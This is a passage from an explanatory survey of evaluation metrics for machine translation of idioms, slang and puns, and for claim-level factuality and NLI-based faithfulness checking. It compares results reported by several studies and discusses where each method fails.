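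A similar problem appears when LLMs edit translations instead of scoring them. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, had six LLMs revise human drafts in 54 languages and compared the results with revisions by professionals. The professionals tended to change drafts that were too literal, while the LLMs tended to leave those alone and change the idiomatic ones. The LLMs' new wording was still mostly freer than what it replaced, so they could evidently produce non-literal translations but were poor at identifying which drafts were too literal.

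### Human ratings of slang, poetry and prose

Tian and colleagues supply the human ratings that the idiom triplets lack. Their dataset, MENT, has 7,530 scored translations between Chinese and English. The source sentences come from four domains: social media, texts about culture-specific things, poetry, and literary prose. Ten systems translated every sentence. They ranged from an older dedicated translation model to LLMs such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

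In MENT, at least two annotators with translation degrees scored each translation from 0 to 4. An understandable but literal translation gets 2, and one that has the right meaning but reads awkwardly gets 3. If the annotators' scores for a sentence's ten translations correlated below 0.7, the sentence went back for another round, and the researchers discarded sentences that stayed in dispute. The human scores are therefore more consistent than scores from ordinary readers would be, but some of the hardest cases are missing.

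The overall agreement score for each metric is the average of twelve figures, scaled to a maximum of 100. Six measure how well the metric ranks the ten systems, and the other six how well it scores individual translations. The last two columns of the table give one of these figures for each direction, the correlation between metric and human scores for individual translations.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Overall agreement | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
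|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | No | 31.9 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| MetricX-24 | No | 41.7 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| CometKiwi | No | 42.8 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-24 | Yes | 56.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | Yes | 64.9 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GEMBA-MQM | No | 68.7 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| COMET | Yes | 69.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GEMBA-DA | No | 77.2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| RATE | No | 80.4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The three trained QE metrics came last by a wide margin. Their rankings of the ten systems barely correlated with the human ranking, with rank correlations between −0.29 and 0.13. Correlations based on the systems' actual scores were much higher, at 0.79 or more. This probably means the metrics could detect one very weak system but could not rank the other nine. Such metrics would be useless for choosing between two good systems on this kind of text.

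GEMBA-DA, with GPT-4o as the judge, did far better without a reference than COMET did with one. It also beat GEMBA-MQM, which used the same LLM. Tian and colleagues chose an overall scale for their human annotators because misunderstood slang tends to spoil a whole sentence and is hard to trace to particular words. The same difficulty may explain why GEMBA-MQM, which has to itemise errors, did worse than GEMBA-DA, which gives a single score. GEMBA-DA may also have done better simply because the human ratings were overall scores too.

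Nearly all of BLEU's 64.9, a respectable score for a metric that counts shared word sequences, comes from how well it ranks systems. On individual translations, it did worse than MetricX-24 with a reference. The way the researchers made the references may also have helped BLEU. For most sentences, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote five translations, and an annotator picked the best and edited it if needed. Annotators edited only 29% of these references, so the rest are Gemini's unaltered output. If stronger systems phrase things more like Gemini, that similarity alone will make BLEU rank them higher.

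The Chinese poems provide a partial check, because their English references came from professional translators. BLEU's correlation with human scores for individual translations was 0.06 on these poems, compared with 0.42 on English poems translated into Chinese, whose references came from Gemini. The source of the references isn't the only difference, because professional translators of classical poetry also take more liberties than a model does. Still, COMET reached 0.41 on the same Chinese poems, which suggests that a learned metric is much less affected by differences in wording between the reference and the candidate.

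### Searching for slang and comparing translations

Tian and colleagues noticed that GEMBA-style LLM judges fail when slang is too recent to be in the LLM's training data and when the LLM scores similar translations inconsistently. They propose RATE, which has a separate component for each problem. A controlling LLM (GLM-4.6) reads the source and then, for up to ten steps, chooses whether to search the web, request a score, compare the translation with others, or stop. GPT-4o does the scoring.

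One example is the Chinese internet phrase "duó sǔn a". Its characters roughly mean "seizing bamboo shoots", but it sounds almost the same as "duō sǔn a", which means "how mean". The search agent looks up the phrase and summarises the explanation. The controller passes this summary to the scoring agent and keeps it for later translations of the same sentence. With this information, the scoring agent gives 0 to the translation "I'm not going to take it" and 4 to "So savage."

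A third translation, "How ridiculous!", is harder to score because it conveys disapproval but misses the meanness. The scoring agent gives it a 2 with less than full confidence, and the controller calls in the comparison agent, which compares it with an earlier translation whose score is known. (For the first comparison on a sentence, the controller writes a bad translation and a good one as reference points.) The comparison agent judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because the order can sway LLM judges. If the new translation wins both times against one with an equal or higher score, its score rises by one point. A win and a tie raise it by half a point, and losses lower it in the same way. "How ridiculous!" beats a translation scored 1, which is consistent with its 2, so its score stays the same.

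Removing the search agent lowers RATE's overall agreement from 80.4 to 77.6, and removing the comparison agent lowers it to 79.0. Removing both lowers it to 76.8, slightly below the simple GEMBA-DA prompt, so the control procedure adds nothing by itself. Search matters mainly for Chinese sources: without it, agreement drops by 5.1 points for Chinese-to-English translation but only 0.5 for English-to-Chinese, presumably because GPT-4o can already interpret most of the English expressions.

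RATE's lead over GEMBA-DA also depends on the translation direction. With GPT-4o in both methods, RATE scored 83.3 against 76.7 from Chinese to English, but 77.4 against 77.7 from English to Chinese. With GLM-4.6 in both, RATE led in both directions, so the near-tie may be specific to GPT-4o.

RATE loses this advantage on ordinary text. On English–German translations from WMT's 2023 competition, it ranked systems as well as the best metrics did, but its correlation with human scores for individual segments was only 0.39, compared with 0.63 for the QE version of MetricX-23, which came last on MENT. A developer with mixed material might therefore do best to use a trained metric for plain prose and an LLM judge for figurative passages, although none of these studies tested that combination.

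### Why MetricX-24 passes one test and fails another

MetricX-24 is among the best systems on the idiom triplets but among the worst on MENT when it has no reference. Model size could partly explain this, since Tian and colleagues used the 3.7-billion-parameter version and the strongest results on the triplets came from the 13-billion-parameter one. But the smaller version also favoured idiomatic translations in all nine languages, though only narrowly in some.

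The results in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) make model size an unlikely explanation. The team tested the 13-billion-parameter version of MetricX-24 on 900 English translations of Chinese sentences containing idioms, produced by nine systems including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google Translate. Three annotators rated how each system had translated the idiom, giving 0 to good translations and 1 to 3 to flawed ones, depending on severity. Without a reference translation, MetricX-24's scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.15 for CometKiwi and 0.39 for COMET, which used a reference.

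More importantly, the two candidates in a triplet are usually identical apart from the idiom, and one of them is plainly absurd. Real systems seldom produce such pairs. They translate only part of an idiom, replace it with something vague, or get it right but make a mistake elsewhere in the sentence. The best system in the Chinese study, GPT-4, mishandled 28% of the idioms, mostly by mistranslating them or translating them only partially. MetricX-24 can therefore be good at rejecting absurd translations and still be poor at choosing between "So savage" and "How ridiculous!"

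Yang and colleagues tested MetricX-24 on both inserted errors and real systems' errors, using the same material. When they asked GPT-4o to insert a literal rendering of the idiom into a good translation, the metric scored the good translation higher than the altered one 72% of the time. When the good and bad translations of a sentence both came from real systems, it scored the good one higher only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 72% figure may be an underestimate, because GPT-4o did not always insert the error.

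The source language may also matter. The triplets all start from English, whereas many Chinese idioms allude to classical stories that a reader has to know. The study's word-for-word translation of one such idiom, "Xiang Zhuang's sword dance is aimed at Pei Gong", is fluent English but means nothing to readers who don't know about the banquet where the dance concealed an assassination attempt.

The correlation of 0.09 is a somewhat unfair measure of MetricX-24, however, because the annotators rated only the idiom while the metric scored the whole sentence. Correctly penalizing an error elsewhere in the sentence would therefore lower the correlation. Giving a metric only the idiom and its translation removes that problem. COMET's correlation then rose from 0.39 to 0.47, but MetricX-24's, without a reference, fell to −0.21, meaning it tended to score worse translations higher. Without the surrounding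 sentence, a QE metric may have little to judge by except the literal meaning of the idiom's words.

As a remedy, the researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 family to judge translations of Chinese idioms. They used 450 labelled examples, each with the idiom, the source sentence and the translation, and tested the judges on output from newer translation systems. They scored the judges by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising good and bad translations. The best trained judge reached 0.68, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o with a plain prompt and 0.46 for MetricX-24 without a reference. Accepting every translation would score 0.38. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.60 because it then accepted more bad translations. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.68 is welcome but small for a judge that handles only one language pair and has to be told which phrase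 is the idiom.

### What a reference contributes

COMET performed much better on Urdu. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (Khan and Akter, 2025), three native speakers rated 1,000 English translations from ten systems on accuracy of meaning, fluency, and how well they worked as English equivalents. For the translations by Gemini 3, COMET's rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.845, while BLEU's was 0.166.

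COMET had a reference translation in this study, which made its task much easier. The Urdu idiom for a hopelessly small amount is "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth", and the reference translation is "a drop in the ocean". Candidates can therefore be scored by comparing them with the reference in English, even if COMET can't interpret the Urdu idiom. It only has to detect that "Cumin in a camel's mouth" is far from "a drop in the ocean", whereas "barely anything" is fairly close. BLEU would score both candidates close to zero.

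The gap between 0.845 for Urdu and 0.39 for Chinese, where COMET also had a reference, probably has several causes. The Urdu sentences average under ten words, and the idiom takes up nearly seven of them, so little else can affect the score. The Urdu raters also judged the whole translation, as COMET does, and a third of their rating was for fluency, which learned metrics measure well. The 0.845 figure comes from 100 translations by one system, but Khan and Akter found COMET consistently better than BLEU across the ten systems, so COMET's advantage over BLEU is more certain than the exact figure.

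They also point to a possible bias in their materials. GPT-5 drafted the sentences and English translations, and bilingual reviewers corrected them. A metric that compares candidates with such references could favour systems that write like GPT-5, just as MENT's Gemini references could favour systems that write like Gemini.

### Puns

A metric can misjudge a translated pun even when it has good reference translations. "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus" works because "focus" can mean either a camera's focus or a person's concentration. One French translator used "objectif", which means both a lens and a goal. A translation that said the photographers lose their concentration would be accurate and fluent but would not keep the joke.

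Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026), in *Puns Lost in Translation*, collected French translations of 307 English puns from three sources: professional translators, systems that translated literally, and DSGT, a system designed for puns. A translation counted as successful if it kept both the meaning and some wordplay. All of the professional translations succeeded, as did 77% of DSGT's and 36% of the literal ones. The researchers also mixed professional and literal translations in nine proportions, giving them twelve sets of known quality to rank.

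XCOMET, a learned metric that used references here, barely separated the best set from the worst, giving the professional translations 76.85 out of 100 and the literal ones 76.45. Its rank correlation with human judgement over the twelve sets was −0.08, and CometKiwi's was −0.21. BLEU's correlation was 0.56, but it ranked DSGT last, well below the literal translations, although every reference it used contained wordplay. The references for a pun tend to share the plain part of the sentence and differ in the part that carries the joke. A literal translation can therefore match the plain part word for word, while a successful pun may not match the pun in any reference.

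GEMBA-MQM did better overall, with correlations of 0.6 when GPT-5.1 was the judge and 0.8 with a Gemini 3 model. But its list of error types has no entry for lost wordplay, so a translation can ruin the joke without losing any points. Both judges also scored DSGT above the professionals. GPT-5.1 gave it 74.9 against their 57.4, even though human annotators had judged nearly a quarter of DSGT's translations to be failures. Ermakova and colleagues suspect that LLM judges favour text written by other LLMs, which would be a serious problem wherever developers use such scores to choose or train translation systems.

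When asked directly whether a translation contains wordplay, LLM judges accepted many translations that had none. In a second collection of translations, human annotators found wordplay in 44%, GPT-5.1 in 64% and the Gemini model in 83%. The judges were also given the English pun, which may have led them to accept translations that had lost it.

The researchers' own measure checks only whether a candidate translation contains any of the words that annotators marked as carrying the double meaning in each reference, such as "objectif". Its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.95 over the twelve sets. Nine of those sets are mixtures of two others, which makes them easier to rank, but the measure also reached 0.95 on nine real competition entries, compared with 0.38 for BLEU.

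The measure is much less reliable for a single translation. Only 60% of the professional translations contained one of the marked words, so using it as a pass-or-fail test would reject the other 40%, all of them successful puns. Most of these false rejections occurred because the translator had found a pun that wasn't on the list. The task calls for new puns, which a list of existing ones can't include.

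## Splitting an output into separate claims

Word overlap, answer matching and translation metrics give a whole output one score, which doesn't suit a long answer that may contain thirty statements, some true and some false. Claim checking instead tests each statement separately, but it can easily lose the meaning readers take from how the statements fit together.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most later claim checkers build on. They asked language models to write short biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. An early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each give one piece of information, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the precision of its claims:

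precision = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. Small units matter because a sentence often contains several facts, and about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version built on open models, keeps all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, and warned that the method may not suit nuanced text or text that deceives by implication.

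Precision also ignores omissions. One biography of Mary I of England says that she lost her place in the line of succession and that she became queen, but never explains how she regained her place. Some later methods add a measure of recall. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with 14 claims, 6 supported, so precision is 0.43. If a good answer should contain 7 supported claims, recall is 6/7 and the combined F1 score is 0.57. Adding recall penalises short answers, but it only counts claims and doesn't measure whether the missing one was important.

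Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split the output into claims and check them. With the best settings for each model, its scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. It could still have misjudged more than 2% of individual claims, because a wrongly rejected claim and a wrongly accepted one cancel out in the average. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but the smaller model gave more accurate overall scores for two of the three systems because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were more evenly balanced.

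### An ironic sentence in two pieces

Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor called his new stadium a triumph, that it ran far over budget, and that voters removed him because of it. A model summarises the report as "The mayor lost his seat over his 'triumph'." The summary is accurate, and most readers will understand from the quotation marks that the writer doesn't consider the stadium a triumph.

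An extractor might split the sentence into two claims, "The mayor had a triumph" and "The mayor lost his seat." The newspaper describes an expensive failure, so the checker marks the triumph as unsupported and the lost seat as supported. Precision is 1/2, the same as for a summary in which half the claims are invented.

The same split can hide an error. Suppose the newspaper had instead blamed the mayor's defeat on a bribery scandal. The summary would be wrong about its main point but would still score 1/2, because neither claim includes the reason he lost. If the extractor left out "triumph" as opinion, the accurate summary and the wrong one would both score 1.

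The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits the summary. If it also extracted "The city had a mayor" and "The mayor had a seat", precision would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 without any change to the summary. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WILDCLAIMS*, ran two extraction methods on the same 3,000 ChatGPT conversations with the same language model. One produced 31,108 claims and the other 90,797. Precision scores from different extractors are therefore not comparable.

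### What separate claims leave out

Extractors can easily drop hedges and attributions. If a model writes "The drug may ease pain, according to its maker" and the extractor records "The drug eases pain", the checker may reject a claim that the model never made. Models also drop attributions themselves. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective, often because the system had copied an opinion from Wikipedia as if it were fact. One was a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman. An extractor would introduce the same error if it dropped "a journalist wrote" from an output that included it.

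Presuppositions are hard to extract because the sentences that contain them are usually about something else. In one conversation that Joko and colleagues describe, a user asked ChatGPT to improve a freelancer's profile. The new profile mentioned market research with two named software products, which presupposes that the products can be used for market research. An extractor that takes only stated facts would miss that claim.

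A false presupposition can also make an output fail on several claims. If a biography wrongly says that an actor won an Oscar and then describes her acceptance speech, every claim about the speech depends on the original mistake. FActScore's annotators labelled such claims "irrelevant", but they count as failures in the score. The annotators gave this label to 14% of InstructGPT's claims, mostly because the claims depended on an earlier mistake.

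Separating a claim from the question it answers can remove an implicature. A model asked which ministers opposed a war might reply, "The health minister did", which implies that no other minister did. The extracted claim, "The health minister opposed the war", is true even if three others opposed it, so the answer gets a full score.

Splitting an output into separate claims can lose the meaning implied by the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A false version uses the same events but has Amy go out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike's violence. Readers draw that conclusion because people normally tell events in the order they happened, as Grice's maxim of manner requires.

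The team built 1,303 test items from summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote the shuffled events up as a new story. Two people checked 200 of these stories and found that nearly all changed the meaning while leaving the individual events intact.

A good metric should score the true summary above the false one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as the checker, did so 50.5% of the time and tended to give both versions high scores. The same model succeeded 64.2% of the time when it judged the whole summary at once, so splitting it into claims removed nearly all of the model's modest ability to detect the deception.

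Zheng and colleagues propose a repair called DoveScore, which separates events from fixed descriptions and compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events)

Four events form six pairs, so a summary that swaps one pair has an order score of 5/6, or 0.83. DoveScore multiplies the share of supported events by this score, then averages the result with the share of supported descriptions, weighting each by how many claims it covers. It ranked the true summary higher 65.3% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-4o mini did by reading the whole text. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini at both tasks, but a better model wouldn't fix plain FActScore, because the claims the model receives contain no information about the order of events.

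*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) applies the same idea to fake news, using articles that arrange real events from Wikipedia in a misleading chronology. Shared names cause a similar failure. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines facts about different people called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%.

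### Making each claim stand alone

Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the usual definition, which requires that a reader can understand the claim without further context and that the claim means the same alone as it did in context. "The mayor had a triumph" meets the first condition but fails the second, because it means the opposite of what the writer meant. A checker could not tell from the claim alone that something is missing.

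Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't apply this definition consistently. Their example claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, seems complete, but a checker might reject it after finding that Smith opposes regulating AI. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency seems incomplete, but only one court fits that description.

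They therefore propose testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker looks for evidence for each version separately. If it finds support for only one version, the short claim lacked something important. A claim can also pass for the wrong reason. "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because of a page about a building architect, although the original sentence was about Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller and immigration policy. The test detects this by checking whether the evidence for the short version also supports the full one.

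This test isn't designed for irony, because it requires the fuller version to entail the original claim. No accurate account of the stadium entails that the mayor had a triumph. An ironic claim has to fail a separate check of whether it follows from the text, and that check works only if the model running it recognises the irony.

The paper also introduces an extractor called Claimify, which works in three stages:

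1. It drops material that nobody could verify, such as opinions.
2. It looks for ambiguous wording. If the question and surrounding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation, it rewrites the sentence accordingly. Otherwise it discards the sentence.
3. It splits what remains into claims and puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

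Metropolitansky and Larson compared it with three earlier extractors (VeriScore, SAFE and DnD) on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout. The last column of the table gives the share of claims that passed the test for missing context, using evidence from Google.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
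| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify's advantage on context is only about two percentage points, and its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant with evidence from Bing. Its coverage advantage over VeriScore is much larger. VeriScore misses 44% of the verifiable details, and an error that the extractor misses can't lower an output's precision. Claimify carries a similar risk because it discards ambiguous sentences, so a sentence with one true reading and one false one never reaches the checker.

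The 99% figure probably overstates how well Claimify would handle implied meaning. Copilot's answers summarise web searches and are unlikely to contain much irony. Claimify also checks mainly for ambiguity in grammar or in what a word refers to, and "triumph" in the mayor's sentence has neither kind.

### Attaching qualifiers to a fact

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep context without making claims too large. Their example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A strict splitter would extract "France has a population of 64.5 million", and a source that counts the overseas departments would contradict that claim. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim fail.

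TriQua stores the core of the sentence as a subject, a relation and an object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker sees all the parts together but can mark each one wrong separately:

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units

The core counts as one unit, as does each qualifier, and repeated units count only once. If only the year is wrong, the sentence about France scores 2/3 instead of 0.

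Liu and colleagues compared each method's scores with human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses the same three-part facts without qualifiers. Qualifiers made more difference on answers about abstract subjects, where an LLM judge found that 98.5% of TriQua's facts followed from the text, compared with 92.9% of RefChecker's. More of VeriScore's claims made sense on their own (98.0%, compared with 95.4% for TriQua), but Liu and colleagues noticed that VeriScore sometimes achieved this by adding information that wasn't in the text.

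A qualifier can also state a cause. TriQua could split the plainly worded summary "The stadium cost the mayor his seat" into the claim that the mayor lost his seat and a qualifier giving the stadium as the reason. The checker would then catch the error if the real reason was bribery. TriQua's instructions also require the extractor to keep words such as "may" and "not", and to keep track of who said what.

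But the same instructions forbid implicit facts and interpretations, so the extractor can't record what the quotation marks around "triumph" imply. It also can't record that Amy's outing provoked Mike's violence if the story only suggests this through the order of events.

### Copying claims or interpreting them

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, restrict their extractor even further. To prevent it from silently correcting mistakes, they instruct it to copy claims exactly as written, even implausible ones, and not to "fix, rephrase, or interpret" them. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the example of a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty's birth. If the extractor replaces it with the correct date, the claim passes and the output gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

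Copying sentences verbatim mainly risks false rejections. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns separated from the names they refer to lead to spurious contradictions. They prompt for "standalone sentences exactly as stated", but a sentence that begins with "She" can't be both. Irony causes the same problem, because a copied "triumph" is still read literally. False rejections do more damage in their system than in FActScore, because their system flags a whole output if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

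An extractor that may interpret could instead write, "The stadium that the mayor called a triumph cost him his seat", which is correct. But an extractor that is free to resolve irony can also repair the output's errors, which makes false acceptances more likely. It can also cause false rejections by adding something untrue that the output never said. About 11% of DnD's claims in the Claimify comparison did not follow from the text. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise because they let a reviewer see which words the extractor inferred. Adding whole implied claims to the list before checking would go further.

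Another safeguard is to check the extractor's work. Huang trained a model to check whether each claim follows from the original text and whether the claims together cover all of it. However, the model probably learned to ignore the order of claims, because its training data include shuffled lists labelled as complete. The coverage check may therefore miss cases where splitting has lost the order of events.

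### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting seems to do more harm than good when the model is strong and the claims are short. Liu and colleagues tested this on difficult claims that came with their evidence, so the checker didn't need to search for any. The table gives F1 scores for two sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Method | 397 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
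| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

TriQua performed worse mainly because it rejected claims that the evidence supported. It rejects a whole claim if any part fails, so small error rates add up quickly. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of true parts and its errors are independent, it accepts a true claim with five parts only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time.

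Splitting can be more useful when the checker is weak. Oukelmoun and colleagues used a small entailment classifier to find unfaithful summaries of news articles. When it checked each summary whole, it caught 52% of the unfaithful ones, and 83% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. When it checked claims extracted by the model Gemma 2, it caught 96%, but only 64% of its flags were right. Some of the change may have come from dividing the article into smaller pieces, which their system also did but the whole-summary test didn't.

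The number of claims matters too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares extractors in six settings, from single sentences to long answers. FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and a macro-F1 of 65.5. DyDecomp, which often leaves a text whole, produced 1.7 claims and scored 65.9. The paper's own extractor produced 8.1 claims and scored 71.8. It is instructed to identify causes, time order, attributions and negations before it splits a sentence, so that the claims can preserve them. But an extractor given the same instructions without special training scored 69.2, slightly below VeriScore's 69.8, so most of the advantage probably comes from the training.

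DyDecomp shows the risk of splitting too little. On long Copilot answers, it correctly labelled 94% of supported answers but only 8% of unsupported ones. Finer splitting made the results more balanced but hardly improved them overall. No method in the comparison exceeded a balanced accuracy of 57% on these answers, where guessing would give 50%.

Results also depend on whether each smaller claim gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when the checker had evidence matched to each smaller claim. When the checker reused the original claim's evidence, splitting barely changed F1 on that dataset and lowered it by 0.07 on another. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) found that splitting helped a search system find better evidence for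 numerical claims but improved the final verdicts less.

*Think Right, Not More* (2025), which also studied numerical claims, found that splitting them into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse. Some of the questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning shifted to those from the main point. "Did the mayor have a triumph?" would be a similar distraction.

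## Entailment classifiers and inferences left unstated

Once a claim checker has a list of claims, it must determine whether the source supports each one. Many checkers use an entailment classifier for this, which compares a premise (here the source) with a hypothesis (the claim). It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI).

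The classifier learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled, and it outputs a probability for each label. In the party example, where Sophie answers an invitation by saying that she is too tired, the output might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie claims to be too tired | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sophie would prefer not to attend | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
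| The party will take place outside | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Sophie is excited to attend | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

This classifier puts the fair inference that Sophie would rather stay at home in the same category as a guess about the venue. The task doesn't require this. In logic, a premise must guarantee whatever it entails, but NLI labels usually record what readers think follows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and notes that some of the entailments are really implicatures. A classifier could therefore learn to label the inference about Sophie as entailed if its training data contained enough similar cases.

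### From labels to a faithfulness score

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment classifiers gave the classifier a whole article and summary, which worked badly because it had been trained on much shorter texts. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) give an example of a classifier assigning an entailment probability of 0.91 to a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

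SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simple version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column, which is the best support that any article sentence gives, and averages the results:

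score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. To get a yes-or-no verdict, evaluators choose a threshold that works well on human-labeled summaries. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the numbers in a column. On six datasets, nearly all of them news summaries, this version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version and 61.3% for a classifier given the whole texts.

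By default, both versions use only the entailment probability, so they treat "neutral" as "unfaithful". In the party example, the fair inference would score 0.10, the guess about the venue 0.03 and the contradiction 0.02, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all three. Laban and colleagues also tried giving the trained version the contradiction probability, but balanced accuracy changed by at most one point. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) explicitly count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as unfaithful when they compare NLI-style detectors with human labels.

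The rule made sense in 2021. Laban and colleagues wanted to flag every unsupported addition, even a true one, and cited evidence that what summarisers added at the time was usually false. The case for the rule weakens as models' additions become more accurate.

Comparing single sentences also causes a problem in dialogue. "I am too tired" conveys a refusal only because of the question before it. If a program compares "Sophie declined" with the question and the answer separately, neither line supports it. Laban and colleagues expected a similar problem with summary sentences that merge several article sentences, so they tested blocks of two sentences. Balanced accuracy barely changed (74.7%, compared with 74.4% for single sentences), but sentences in news articles probably depend less on the previous sentence than lines in a conversation do.

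### How rare implied entailments are in training data

Havaldar and colleagues distinguish explicit entailments from implied ones. Explicit entailments follow directly from the wording and grammar, for instance through a synonym or a pronoun, while implied entailments require further reasoning or interpretation. In one of their examples, a shopper named Alex curses himself for forgetting his bag and tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. "Alex needs to purchase a bag" is an explicit entailment, and "The grocery store does not provide free bags" is an implied one.

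To find out how often implied entailments occur in standard NLI datasets, researchers trained Google's language model T5-XXL to distinguish them from explicit entailments and ran it on the test portions of four datasets. They also trained a separate T5-XXL classifier on each of the four datasets and tested each classifier on entailments from their own dataset, INLI.

| Training dataset | Implied share of its entailments | Accuracy on explicit entailments | Accuracy on implied entailments |
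|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.33% | 0.943 | 0.500 |
| MNLI | 3.68% | 0.965 | 0.528 |
| ANLI | 15.66% | 0.983 | 0.714 |
| WANLI | 5.48% | 0.905 | 0.525 |

The classifier trained on MNLI, one of the two training datasets for SummaC's default classifier, recognised 96.5% of the explicit entailments but only 52.8% of the implied ones. A metric that credits only entailment would count the 47% of implied entailments it missed against the summary.

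The classifier trained on ANLI did best, and ANLI also has the largest share of implied cases. ANLI was built by deliberately collecting examples that existing models got wrong. The share of implied cases can't fully explain the results, because SNLI's share is more than twice MNLI's, yet the classifier trained on SNLI did slightly worse. SNLI consists of image descriptions, which may prepare a classifier poorly for conversations.

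These shares are rough. Two of the researchers checked 80 of the model's decisions and agreed with 92% of them. Even a low error rate matters for a share as small as MNLI's. If 5% of the entailments labelled explicit were actually implied, the true share would more than double, though it would still be small.

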